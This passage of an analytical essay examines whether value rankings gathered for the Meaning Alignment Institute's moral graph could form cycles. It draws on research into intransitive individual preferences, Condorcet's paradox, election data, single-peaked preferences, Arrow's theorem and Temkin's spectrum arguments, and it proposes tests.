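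Being persuaded by a story is not necessarily a fault. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear each other's reasons before they vote, and 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. A rater who had never thought about how curiosity relates to discipline may judge the matter better after reading an argument. But real deliberation usually includes someone who argues the other side, and the stories do not.

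Filtering for agreement also has a good defence. The Meaning Alignment Institute calls its process "conservative" about disagreement. The graph is meant to train a model that millions of people may use, and a wrong arrow would train it to favour one value over another against the judgment of many of them. A missing arrow only leaves the choice to the model's discretion, so for training it is reasonable to accept many gaps to avoid a few contested orders. But the filter also makes the finished graph a poor place to look for cycles. Testing whether people's judgments are cyclic requires the votes on every pair, including those the institute discarded.

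A second trial could test how much the stories matter by reversing some of them. If one of each rater's three stories were reversed, 500 raters would give 500 votes on reversed stories, enough for 33 pairs with 15 votes each (own arithmetic). Other raters would judge the original stories about the same pairs. If raters accepted the originals and rejected the reversals, the direction of the arrows would reflect the raters' own judgment. If majorities accepted both, each pair would form a cycle of two arrows, and the order in the first graph would come more from GPT-4 than from the people who voted on it.

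## Cycles that come from single raters

Almost nobody in the 2023 trial had the chance to produce a cycle. Psychologists and economists have looked for cycles in individual choices since the 1950s, mostly with gambles, and they still disagree about whether the cycles they see reflect intransitive preferences. Some think people compare options by rules that reliably produce cycles, even without errors. Others think each person's preferences are transitive at any moment, and the cycles come from errors or from people changing their minds between questions.

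### A careful rater who goes in a circle

Suppose a rater scores three invented values on candour, care and respect for the other person's choice, with 3 as the best score.

| Value | Candour | Care | Respect for choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The rater calls one value wiser than another if it does better on more of the three considerations. X beats Y on candour and care, Y beats Z on candour and respect for choice, and Z beats X on care and respect for choice, so the three judgements form a cycle. The rater has made no mistake and would give the same answers if asked again. A rater who added up the scores would get 6 for every value and call them tied.

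Counting ignores the size of each difference, but rules that take size into account can also produce cycles here. In every comparison, one value leads by one point on two considerations and trails by two points on the third. A rater who gives a two-point gap less than twice the weight of a one-point gap produces a cycle in the same direction as the counting rater. A rater who gives it more than twice the weight, perhaps because a serious lack of candour seems disqualifying, produces a cycle in the opposite direction. The values tie only if the two-point gap gets exactly twice the weight.

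In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) considered people who compare two options one dimension at a time, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. He proved that with three or more dimensions, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference behind it. Someone who scores each option separately and then compares the scores never produces a cycle, whatever the scores are.

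Which method people use may depend on how the information is presented. Tversky argued that voters are more likely to score each candidate as a whole if the candidates present their full programmes one after another, and to compare them dimension by dimension if the campaign goes issue by issue. The transition stories go through the old card's criteria one at a time, which encourages the dimension-by-dimension comparison that can produce cycles.

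### Small differences that add up

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) made an early claim to have found such cycles, based on people's choices among possible marriage partners. He concluded that utility theory often fails to describe people's preferences even approximately, because it assigns a number to each option and the order of numbers is transitive. But his participants made each comparison only once, so the study could not show whether someone had followed a rule or made a mistake. Tversky (1969) listed it among the studies that had found no significant violation of transitivity.

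Tversky designed his own experiments around a rule he thought people use, called a lexicographic semiorder. For example, an employer cares far more about a candidate's intelligence than about experience, but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two candidates differ by 3 IQ points or less, the employer ignores the difference and hires the more experienced one. Otherwise, the employer hires the brighter one. If there are several candidates, each 2 points brighter and a little less experienced than the one before, the employer prefers each candidate to the next but prefers the last to the first, because the small differences in intelligence add up to more than 3 points.

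The first experiment used five gambles, running from *a*, a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, to *e*, an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. The prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1/24 from each gamble to the next. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

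Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weekly sessions, they compared each pair of gambles a total of 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. He checked whether someone who chose *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, also chose *x* over *z* at least half the time. Six of the eight broke this condition, always in the predicted direction, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant by his test. The first participant chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time.

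The second experiment is closer to judging values, because participants weighed the qualities of people. Students chose which of two college applicants to admit, using scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected the participants, keeping 15 of 36. About 31% of their triples of applicants were intransitive. He estimated that people with transitive preferences and this much variation in their answers would produce about 20%, and people following his rule about 30%. In interviews afterwards, none of them had noticed that their choices were intransitive. One who saw the evidence said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but agreed that the rule was a reasonable way to choose.

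Because of the screening, these results show that some people can be led into stable cycles, but not how common such people are. A test of 36 new students gives a rough idea. Thirteen met the screening criterion for the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky made the differences in probability larger, and 8 when he made the differences in prize smaller. The cycles depend on a particular spacing of the options, which Tversky chose in order to produce them.

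Judgments of wisdom could follow the same rule. Suppose a rater puts candour first but disregards small losses of it. A person who used to tell friends hard truths bluntly learns to soften the wording, then to wait for a good moment, then to speak only when asked, and finally to say nothing unpleasant. Each step loses a little candour and clearly gains tact, so the rater sees four gains in wisdom. But the rater would see a loss if the person went straight from blunt honesty to saying nothing unpleasant.

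A moral graph would probably record the four arrows and miss the fifth, because GPT-4 wrote stories about pairs of values that looked like versions of each other, and the two ends of this chain don't. People overlook their own cycles for a similar reason. According to Tversky, someone who has chosen *y* over *x* and then *z* over *y* seldom goes back to compare *z* with *x*. His example is a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089 and accepts one modest extra after another until the price reaches $2,593, although he would not pay $504 for all the extras together. The philosopher Larry Temkin uses chains of small improvements to question whether "better than" is itself transitive, but Tversky explains the cycles with only a shortcut in how people compare options.

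### One person, several orders

The main objection to Tversky is that a person's preferences can be transitive at every moment and still look cyclic when many choices are pooled. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student who offers his adviser two possible meeting places at a time. She picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her preferences on any given day are transitive.

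The same can happen with X, Y and Z. Suppose the rater has only one consideration in mind at a time, and each is equally likely. The rater ranks them X, Y, Z when thinking of candour, Z, X, Y when thinking of care, and Y, Z, X when thinking of respect for choice. Two of the three orders put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. Over many answers, the majority preferences form the same cycle as those of the rater who counts considerations, but only about two thirds of the answers on each pair agree with it. This is a Condorcet cycle within a single rater, with considerations in place of voters.

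Regenwetter and colleagues use the two-thirds limit as a test. In a single order, at most two of the statements "X beats Y", "Y beats Z" and "Z beats X" can be true, so if a person varies between orders, the frequencies of these three answers can add up to at most 2. The rater who counts considerations reaches 3, or 2.7 if a tenth of the answers are slips, and no mixture of orders can produce that. For a cycle of five options the limit is 4. Tversky's first participant reached 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 4.10 (own arithmetic), which is so slightly over the limit that it could easily be chance.

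When Regenwetter and colleagues ran the full test on Tversky's eight participants, six exceeded the limits somewhere, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount, and another was borderline. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which found that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution. With the right one, only one participant significantly violated even Tversky's own condition. In 107 data sets that pooled many people's answers, including May's data, Regenwetter and colleagues found 4 significant violations, about what chance would produce. But pooled answers are weak evidence of whether any single person is consistent.

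Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment is more informative. They recruited 18 undergraduates without screening and repeated Tversky's gambles at present-day prices, with 20 answers for each pair. They added a set of gambles with equal expected values and a set with non-cash prizes such as coffee or film rentals. One participant significantly broke the limits in both cash sets, and nobody else did so in any set.

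This is good evidence that strong, stable cycles are rare, at least with these gambles, but weaker evidence that mild ones are. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would reject the mixture of orders in 77% of cases where it is false, but they calculated this for alternatives drawn at random from everything the mixture rules out. A person who applies Tversky's rule most of the time would be harder to detect. Tversky's first participant behaved almost exactly as the rule predicts, but passed the test comfortably.

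Regenwetter and colleagues also object that these experiments forced people to choose. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles must pick one anyway, and choices that split close to 50/50 can easily form cycles by chance. The moral graph has less of this problem, because raters could say that they were unsure.

### Separating error from preference

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who has retested many of these findings, disagrees with both sides about how to treat errors. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) studied Tversky's gambles in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* and traced the long controversy to an analysis that did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error method, relies on asking the same person the same question twice in one session.

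The method assumes that the person's real preference stays the same during the session, so if the two answers differ, one of them must be a slip. If a person slips with probability *e*, the two answers will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). For example, if 18% of answers change the second time, *e* is 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Researchers can use this error rate to calculate how many cycles slips alone should produce and how often the same cycle should occur twice. If more people repeat a cycle than slips can explain, some of them must really have cyclic preferences.

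Birnbaum has generally found few such people. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of Tversky's type of rule and found that few people's answers fitted any version of it. *Risky decision making* (2016), which he co-wrote, judges the earlier evidence for systematic cycles not decisive. Pogrebna and Butler's *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018) reported cycles that broke both Tversky's condition and the stricter limits used by Regenwetter and colleagues. Birnbaum replied that people who switch between transitive orders and also make errors could have produced those cycles.

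An ambitious recent attempt to settle the dispute uses response times. People choose faster when one option is clearly better, and they make most of their errors when two options are nearly equal, so errors tend to be slow. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) therefore conclude that a person really prefers X to Y if the person chooses X more often than Y within every time limit.

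The rater who has one consideration in mind at a time shows how the criterion works. This rater chooses X over Y by one point two thirds of the time, and Y over X by two points one third of the time. The answers for Y are faster, so within a short enough time limit they outnumber the answers for X, and the criterion is not met. This is the correct result, because X and Y have equal average scores. More generally, if a person varies between transitive orders, the average scores of the options still form an order, so the person's average preferences cannot form a cycle.

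Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the criterion to two older experiments on gambles. One participant chose between a 35% chance of $450, a 38% chance of $425 and a 41% chance of $400. This person preferred the 41% gamble to the 38% gamble 65% of the time, the 38% gamble to the 35% gamble 90% of the time, and the 35% gamble to the 41% gamble 60% of the time. All three preferences met the criterion, so the researchers count this as a real cycle. Another participant's choices formed a similar cycle, with frequencies of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the last preference did not meet the criterion, and the researchers draw no conclusion about that person.

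Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also did a rougher check using response times. Participants broke Tversky's condition on about 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 15% in the second. If noise were responsible, these cycles should usually include a slow answer. But in 54% of them in the first experiment and 90% in the second, every choice was faster than the participant's own median. The researchers conclude that a substantial proportion of the violations reflect real preferences, and they say that no model of transitive preferences and noise can explain them. In the most common cycles, people accepted a chain of small trade-offs but reversed their choice when they saw the total, as Tversky's rule predicts.

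This is the best evidence so far for stable cycles in individuals, but it assumes that quick answers reflect strong preferences. A person who looks only at the prize may answer quickly because the rule is easy to apply, even if the preference is weak. The method would also be hard to use on a moral graph, where response time would mostly reflect how fast the rater reads a story.

### Moral and social items

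Choosing between gambles involves two numerical dimensions and is very different from judging wisdom. *Transitive Mate Preferences*, a preprint by Wang, He and He, reports a newer counterpart to May's study, in which people chose repeatedly between potential partners for short-term and long-term relationships. Four models that assume transitive preferences all explained the choices better than four that allow cycles. This counts against the idea that choices become cyclic whenever people weigh unlike qualities, since choosing a partner involves several of them.

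Choices about public goods are closer to moral choices, because people make them partly on behalf of others. Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, tested transitivity in a study of how to value public and private goods. Their data supported transitivity, and individual participants' orders were highly reliable. When participants were given the choices that had broken transitivity a second time, they reversed most of them, as we would expect if most of their cycles were mistakes.

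Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008) found that people's answers became faster and more consistent as they worked through a long series of pairs. They think people start with imprecise preferences and refine them through practice. Choices about public goods were only slightly less reliable than choices about private ones. If judgments of wisdom follow the same pattern, contradictions are most likely in a rater's first three answers, which are all the trial collected.

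Some researchers have also used the method for judgments with a clear moral side. The U.S. Forest Service's *The Method of Paired Comparisons* lists two studies of how serious people consider environmental losses to be. According to the title of one, perceived seriousness depends on what caused the loss, which suggests that participants were partly judging blame. A person could weigh blame against the size of the damage just as Tversky's students weighed the chance of winning against the prize.

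Studies that publish only a scale of items are less useful here, because a scale gives each item one number and is therefore transitive even if some raters gave cyclic answers. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed in the 1920s that paired comparisons can place items on a scale of importance or preference, as an introductory page also called *The Method of Paired Comparisons* explains. To find the raters with cycles, we need each person's answers to every pair. None of the studies above had raters judge whether somebody had become wiser.

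### Asking the same rater twice

The competing accounts predict different results when a rater judges the same closed triad again. Three kinds of rater illustrate this. The first counts considerations, as in the example of X, Y and Z, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The second judges by one consideration, picked afresh for each answer. The third has a fixed order of wisdom and also gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If all answers are independent, the chances are as follows (own arithmetic).

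| Rater | Cycle in the first round | Same cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Counts considerations, 10% slips | 73% | 53% |
| One consideration at a time | 33% | 9% |
| Fixed order, 10% slips | 9% | 0.7% |

The third rater, for instance, has an 8.1% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) of giving one of the two possible cycles and a 0.9% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) of giving the other. The chance of giving the same cycle twice is 0.081² + 0.009², or about 0.7%.

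A single round is weaker evidence of a stable order than it seems, because the second rater has no stable order but still gives three answers that fit an order two thirds of the time. This would happen even more often if the three stories came one after another, because the rater would probably keep the same consideration in mind throughout. Researchers would need to space the stories out, as they do with gambles.

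This test would be affordable. If 500 raters each judged one closed triad twice, they would give 3,000 judgments, twice as many as in the 2023 trial. If all of them had a fixed order and made mistakes in 10% of their judgments, about 45 would give a cycle in the first round, and about 3 would give the same cycle in both. If 20 of the 500 instead chose by counting considerations, about 14 raters would repeat a cycle (own arithmetic). The test would more easily miss raters who follow Tversky's rule, because their cycles appear only if the triad includes two values that are far apart on the consideration they care about most.

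A rater who accepts any well-told story could also repeat a cycle if the three stories happened to form one. Reversed stories would distinguish this rater from one who counts considerations, because only the second would reject them.

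## Cycles that come from combining consistent raters

Even if every rater passed such a test, a moral graph could still contain cycles, because each arrow combines the judgments of many people. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Economists paid little attention to this result until Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow returned to the problem around 1950.

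Suppose 100 raters each have a fixed order for three values.

| Raters | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 33 | C | A | B |

The first and third groups, 67 raters in total, think A is wiser than B. The first and second groups, also 67 raters, think B is wiser than C, and the second and third, 66 raters, think C is wiser than A. If a majority settles each pair, the arrows are B → A, C → B and A → C, which form a cycle even though every rater is consistent.

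Each group wins two of the three votes. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) note in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that some political scientists have therefore defended cycles as a protection for minorities. In the earlier example of 70 raters against 30, the arrows formed no cycle and the smaller group lost every vote.

A sparse graph could hide this disagreement. If GPT-4 wrote stories about only two of the three pairs, the arrows would form a chain, and the value at the top would depend on which pair was missing. A would be at the top without a story about A and C, B without one about A and B, and C without one about B and C. Committees have a similar problem when they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* explains that the order of the votes then determines the outcome. With the cycle described here, the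 option that enters last wins.

### How large the majorities can be

A consistent rater can endorse at most two of the three arrows in a three-arrow cycle, so the shares of raters who endorse each arrow add up to at most 200%. The example reaches this limit exactly (67 + 67 + 66). Regenwetter and colleagues applied the same limit to one person's repeated answers instead of to answers from different raters. In a cycle of *k* arrows, a consistent rater can endorse at most *k* − 1, so the shares add up to at most (*k* − 1) × 100%, and at least one arrow must have a share of (*k* − 1)/*k* or less.

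If every arrow needs the support of more than two thirds of raters, consistent raters cannot produce a cycle of three values, but they can produce longer ones. Suppose four groups of 25 raters rank four values ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Then 75% put A over B, 75% B over C, 75% C over D, and 75% D over A. A 70% threshold keeps all four arrows, which form a cycle. Raters split evenly on A against C and on B against D, so the graph has no arrow within either pair, and a check of closed triads would miss the cycle. To rule out every cycle among the trial's 85 cards, the threshold would have to be above 84/85, or 98.8% (own arithmetic).

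Researchers can also use the limit to detect inconsistent raters. If three arrows form a cycle and 70% of raters endorse each one, the shares add up to 210%. Let *c* be the share of raters who endorse all three arrows. Everyone else endorses at most two, so 3*c* + 2(1 − *c*) must be at least 2.1, and *c* must be at least 10%. Researchers could learn this without showing any rater all three pairs, as long as a random sample of the same population judged each pair. But they would need more votes than the trial collected. With 15 raters per arrow, the sum of three shares near 70% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, twice the 10-point excess over 200% that they would need to detect.

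The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 rule limits opposition instead of requiring a large majority, and its raters could call two values unrelated. A version of the bound still holds. In a three-value cycle, a rater with a transitive order who sees a gain in two steps must see a loss in the third. If all three arrows have majority support, their shares of support add up to more than 150%, so more than half of the raters must see two gains. Each of those raters also sees one loss, so the three shares of opposition add up to more than 50%, and more than a sixth of raters oppose at least one arrow. Consistent raters therefore could not produce a three-value cycle if the institute required a majority and dropped every arrow that more than a sixth of raters opposed.

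### When different raters judge different pairs

These limits hold only if the same population judges every arrow. The trial did not meet this condition, because it showed raters the stories closest in meaning to their own card.

Suppose that the 100 raters in Condorcet's example each submit the value they rank second, and that each judges only the two stories that involve it. The first group submits B, the second C and the third A. The first and third groups judge A against B, and all put A first. The first and second groups all put B above C, and the second and third all put C above A. Every arrow of the cycle is unanimous, so the shares add up to 300%. No agreement filter would remove any of these arrows, because the raters who would disagree with an arrow never saw its story.

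The matching can also hide a cycle. If each group had submitted the value it ranks first, the first and second groups would have judged A against B and split 34 to 33. The other two pairs would have split almost as evenly, and the rule against contested arrows would have removed all three arrows.

The published results do not show how often either of these happened. But the unanimous example is plausible, since the procedure assumes that people often recognise some values as wiser than their own and others as less wise. The example also gives another possible reason why raters in the trial so seldom disagreed about direction. Showing each rater at least one story picked at random would show whether people with more distant values vote differently.

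### How often majorities form cycles

If three raters each rank three values at random, the probability of a cycle is 5.6%. Each rater has 6 possible orders, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only when the raters hold the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the three reversed orders. Each set can be assigned to the raters in 6 ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle. The probability rises towards 8.8% as the number of raters grows.

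The number of options matters more. With 25 raters, the chance that no option beats all the others is 8.4% for three options, 24.2% for five and 47.5% for ten.

These figures assume that every rater picks an order independently. Another common model treats every way of dividing the raters among the six orders as equally likely, which makes lopsided divisions more common. *On the likelihood of single-peaked preferences* gives a formula for this case by the voting theorist William Gehrlein. With three options and an odd number *n* of raters, the chance that one option beats both others is 15(*n* + 3)²/(16(*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)). For 15 raters this is 94.0%, so the chance of a cycle is 6.0%.

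Real voters produce far fewer cycles. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked several large collections of ranked ballots for a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Barbaro and Kurella looked for one in surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries.

| Data | Elections or polls | No Condorcet winner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked ballots | 538 | 0.4% | Todd and Volić |
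| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1.3% | Todd and Volić |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0% | Todd and Volić |
| National election surveys | 253 | 0.4% | Barbaro and Kurella |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 26.4% | Todd and Volić |

The national surveys are the clearest test of whether combining consistent people's orders produces cycles. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into an order. An order based on ratings is always transitive, so inconsistent respondents could not have caused a cycle. If respondents had ranked seven parties at random in every survey, about 90 of the 253 elections would have had no winner (own arithmetic).

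Barbaro and Kurella found one such election, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, and even that case is doubtful. Of the 10,000 new samples they drew from the respondents, 73.9% had no cycle. When they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups, the cycle disappeared. In four other elections, a cycle formed among parties or candidates below the winner.

Older studies reported more cycles, with a combined 25 in 265 elections (9.4%). That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. Van Deemen reviewed this work in 2014 and concluded that the practical importance of the paradox was unsettled.

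The two American cycles, in Minneapolis in 2021 and Oakland in 2022, were very close. In Minneapolis, where about 10,000 people voted, the three majorities in the cycle had margins of 225, 73 and 15 votes. In Oakland the margins were 557, 299 and 46. All six majorities were far below the two-thirds limit, and any reasonable agreement filter would have removed them. Minneapolis voters could not rank all five candidates, and *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) suggests that the cycle might have disappeared if they could have.

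The internet polls are more like the moral graph than large elections are, because they have few voters and many options. The polls with a winner had on average 33 ballots and 9 options. Some of the other 26.4% must have ended in ties rather than cycles, but Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes and in only 2.1% of those with at least 100. Because so few votes decide each arrow of the moral graph, cycles are probably more common in it than in large elections.

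How often one option beats all the others also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers rankings from many areas besides politics. One option beat all the others in 86% of them, but in only 37% of the city rankings. In another 28% of the city rankings, an option was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. In the remaining 35% or so, every option lost to at least one other.

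The poll in Kurrild-Klitgaard's (2001) *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* is closer in format to the moral graph, because it asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. The majorities formed a cycle, but with pairwise questions, some of the cycle could come from voters who contradicted themselves. This can't be ruled out from the majorities alone, without comparing their shares with the 200% limit.

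### Preferences along a line

Theorists often study random rankings because they are a hard case. Regenwetter et al. (2007), in *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*, complain that the theory of voting "routinely highlights worst-case scenarios". Real voters' rankings have more structure, and Black showed in 1948 that cycles are impossible when preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side.

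Suppose raters see three invented values for the abortion scenario, Scripture, Mentors and Autonomy, as a line from religious authority to personal choice, with Mentors in the middle. Then nobody will rank Mentors last. If a majority puts Scripture above Mentors, everyone in that majority also puts Mentors above Autonomy, and therefore Scripture above Autonomy. The arrows then cannot form a cycle, because that would need a majority for Autonomy over Scripture. The same argument, starting from a majority for Autonomy over Mentors, rules out a cycle in the other direction. In Condorcet's example, each of the three values is ranked last by one of the groups, so this argument does not apply.

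Raters with single-peaked preferences can still disagree sharply. Suppose 45% of raters rank the values Scripture, Mentors, Autonomy, 40% rank them Autonomy, Mentors, Scripture, and 15% rank them Mentors, Autonomy, Scripture. Then 60% put Mentors above Autonomy, 55% put Mentors above Scripture, and 55% put Autonomy above Scripture. Majority rule gives the order Mentors, Autonomy, Scripture, but only 15% of raters hold that order, and the other 85% belong to two groups with exactly opposite orders. A deeply divided population can therefore produce a graph without cycles, as long as raters agree on the dimension along which they differ.

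This is a serious problem for treating a lack of cycles as evidence of a shared order of wisdom. Voters' preferences among political parties produce few cycles, even though voters disagree about which party is best. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that one or a few lines of conflict shape most people's views of parties, so their preferences are close enough to single-peaked to avoid cycles most of the time. Raters who see the abortion cards in terms of a familiar political conflict would also produce few cycles.

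The protection is much weaker if raters judge by several dimensions at once. Barbaro and Kurella explain that with more than one dimension, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only if the voters' ideal positions have an unlikely symmetry. Without that symmetry, a cycle among three options can extend to the whole set. For example, the majorities over the values X, Y and Z in the previous section would form a cycle if a third of raters cared only about candour, a third only about care and a third only about respect for choice. Raters plausibly do judge by several dimensions, because values cards list several things to pay attention to.

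### Whether stories bring raters closer to a line

Deliberation may make preferences more single-peaked. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean reported evidence for this in 2013. *Deliberative Democracy and Incompatibilities of Choice Norms* explains why such findings are encouraging. If preferences are single-peaked, majority votes give a complete and transitive order as well as a clear winner. People who discuss an issue may still disagree about the answer, but they can come to agree on which options lie between which extremes.

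Transition stories, which Klingefjord and colleagues liken to deliberation, could have a similar effect. Each story names a concern that the two values share, so raters who had been thinking about different things would judge the pair by the same standard.

But single-peakedness concerns at least three values, and each story covers only two. If one story compares A and B as ways of being useful, another compares B and C as ways of offering comfort, and a third compares C and A as ways of preventing harm, raters judge the values along three dimensions instead of one. They may then agree more about every pair without getting closer to a common view of all three. This could even create a cycle among raters whose original orders were single-peaked. Each story also argues for only one side, so evidence about deliberation may not apply.

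Researchers could test the effect by asking raters to rank three cards before and after they read the stories. With three values, the share of raters who fit the best possible line is 100% minus the smallest share who rank any one value last. This share is 67% in Condorcet's example and 100% in the example with Scripture, Mentors and Autonomy. If the stories work like deliberation, it should rise even among raters who still disagree about which value is wisest. The trial did not ask for rankings, so its published results cannot show whether this happens.

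### Whether richer information avoids the problem

Klingefjord and colleagues think their procedure may get around some obstacles in social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The best known is Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a transitive collective order and also meet three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, order any two options based only on how people rank those two, and not simply copy one person.

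The economist Amartya Sen, whom Klingefjord and colleagues quote, thought one lesson of the theorem was to use more information than rankings. The moral graph collects more, including the criteria on each card, the context of each arrow, and people's views on how values fit together. Klingefjord and colleagues believe this kind of information can overcome the impasses, but say exploring this fully is beyond the scope of their paper.

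Most of the extra information is used before anyone votes, to help GPT-4 choose the pairs and write the stories. A majority of yes votes then decides each arrow separately. This rule, which produces Condorcet's cycle, meets Arrow's other conditions but does not guarantee a transitive order. The votes contain even less information than full rankings would, because each rater judges only three pairs. Raters also do not say how much wiser one value is than another.

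The extra information, most clearly the contexts, could still make cycles rarer by changing what people vote on. Suppose the three groups in Condorcet's example disagree only because the first pictures a girl in distress, the second a girl who wants facts, and the third a girl whose family is pressuring her. If each situation had its own context, all 100 raters might agree on the order in each, and the cycle would disappear. But finer contexts will not help if the groups disagree about the same situation.

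A balancing value can produce a clear winner without removing the cycle. Suppose someone proposes a fourth value, D, and 60% of raters judge it wiser than each of the other three. D then wins, and the cycle between A, B and C would not affect a model trained only on the winning value. The cycle still matters if raters find D unsuitable in some context, or if the developer wants to use the whole graph.

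Neither remedy contradicts Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. A procedure can do well in practice if the sets that produce cycles seldom occur. But they also seldom occur in large elections, where voters submit only a ranking. That the trial found only one cycle is therefore little evidence that richer information kept cycles rare. To show that it did, researchers would need to find more cycles when similar groups rank the same cards without stories or contexts.

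Voting, which Klingefjord and colleagues suggest as a fallback when a cycle reflects a power struggle, would not necessarily help. If the raters are divided as in Condorcet's example, another round of majority votes on the same pairs would produce the same cycle.

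## The case that "wiser than" can itself run in a circle

Careless answers, rules of thumb and majority votes can all produce cycles among values that do have an order. Some philosophers suspect that even careful comparisons could form a circle, because "better than" itself may not be transitive. Their main evidence is the spectrum argument, in which a series of small steps that each seem to make things worse ends in something that seems better than the start.

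### From torture to mosquito bites

Larry Temkin questioned the transitivity of "better than" in a 1987 article, using cases about populations of different sizes. His article prompted Stuart Rachels to work out the first spectrum argument, and Temkin built on Rachels's example in a 1996 article. In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (2014), a short introduction to his 2012 book, Temkin presents the argument through two questions he has put to thousands of people.

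The first question is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter, slightly stronger pain. The second question compares two very long lives. One contains 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, followed by a pill that erases the memory of it. The other contains 16 bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the life without torture, however long the two lives last. When Temkin put both questions to about 40 people at a lecture, all of them gave the common answer to the first, and all but one gave the common answer to the second.

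The two answers conflict because a series of pains, each slightly milder and much longer than the last, can lead from the torture to the extra bite. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) describes Rachels's version, which has 26 experiences. A is one year of excruciating agony, B is two years of slightly less intense pain, C is four years of pain slightly less intense than B's, and so on. Z is 2^25 years, or about 33.6 million years, of something like the discomfort of a hangnail. Each experience seems worse than the one before it, yet A seems worse than Z.

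The argument has four premises:

1. **Small steps.** A slightly milder pain is worse than a stronger one if it lasts much longer.
2. **Large gaps.** A very mild pain is better than a long period of agony, no matter how long the mild pain lasts.
3. **A finite series.** A limited number of slight steps leads from agony to very mild pain.
4. **Transitivity.** If X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.

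The first and third premises imply that each experience in the series is worse than the one before it. By transitivity, these 25 comparisons imply that Z is worse than A, which contradicts the second premise. At least one premise is therefore false, but the argument doesn't show which.

Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails. He now thinks he has shown only that the premises are incompatible, and he compares himself to a juggler who must let one of several precious balls drop but keeps rescuing whichever one is falling. Shelly Kagan agrees in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) that the premises conflict, but he is not inclined to give up transitivity in most of Temkin's examples. The example that troubles him involves infinity.

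### Different considerations for different pairs

Temkin explains how transitivity could fail by contrasting two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. We could then give each outcome a number, or a range of numbers, for how good it is, and "better than" would be transitive because "higher than" is. On the Essentially Comparative View, which considerations count in judging an outcome, and how much, can depend on what it is compared with.

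The spectrum fits the second view. When people compare neighbouring pains, they roughly multiply intensity by duration. When they compare the two ends, they instead ask what each pain would do to a life. Torture would ruin two years of it, while one more mosquito bite a month would hardly affect it. Judgments made on these different grounds may not fit into one order.

The contrast between the two views may be too sharp, though. Persson, in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, argues that transitivity can also fail on the Internal Aspects View, because two things can be exactly alike in value and still differ in the features that give them their value. The rater who counted considerations in the example of X, Y and Z is a simpler case. Each value's scores for candour, care and respect for choice stayed the same in every comparison, yet the rater still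 ranked the values in a circle. Transitivity also requires a way of combining fixed features into one overall score.

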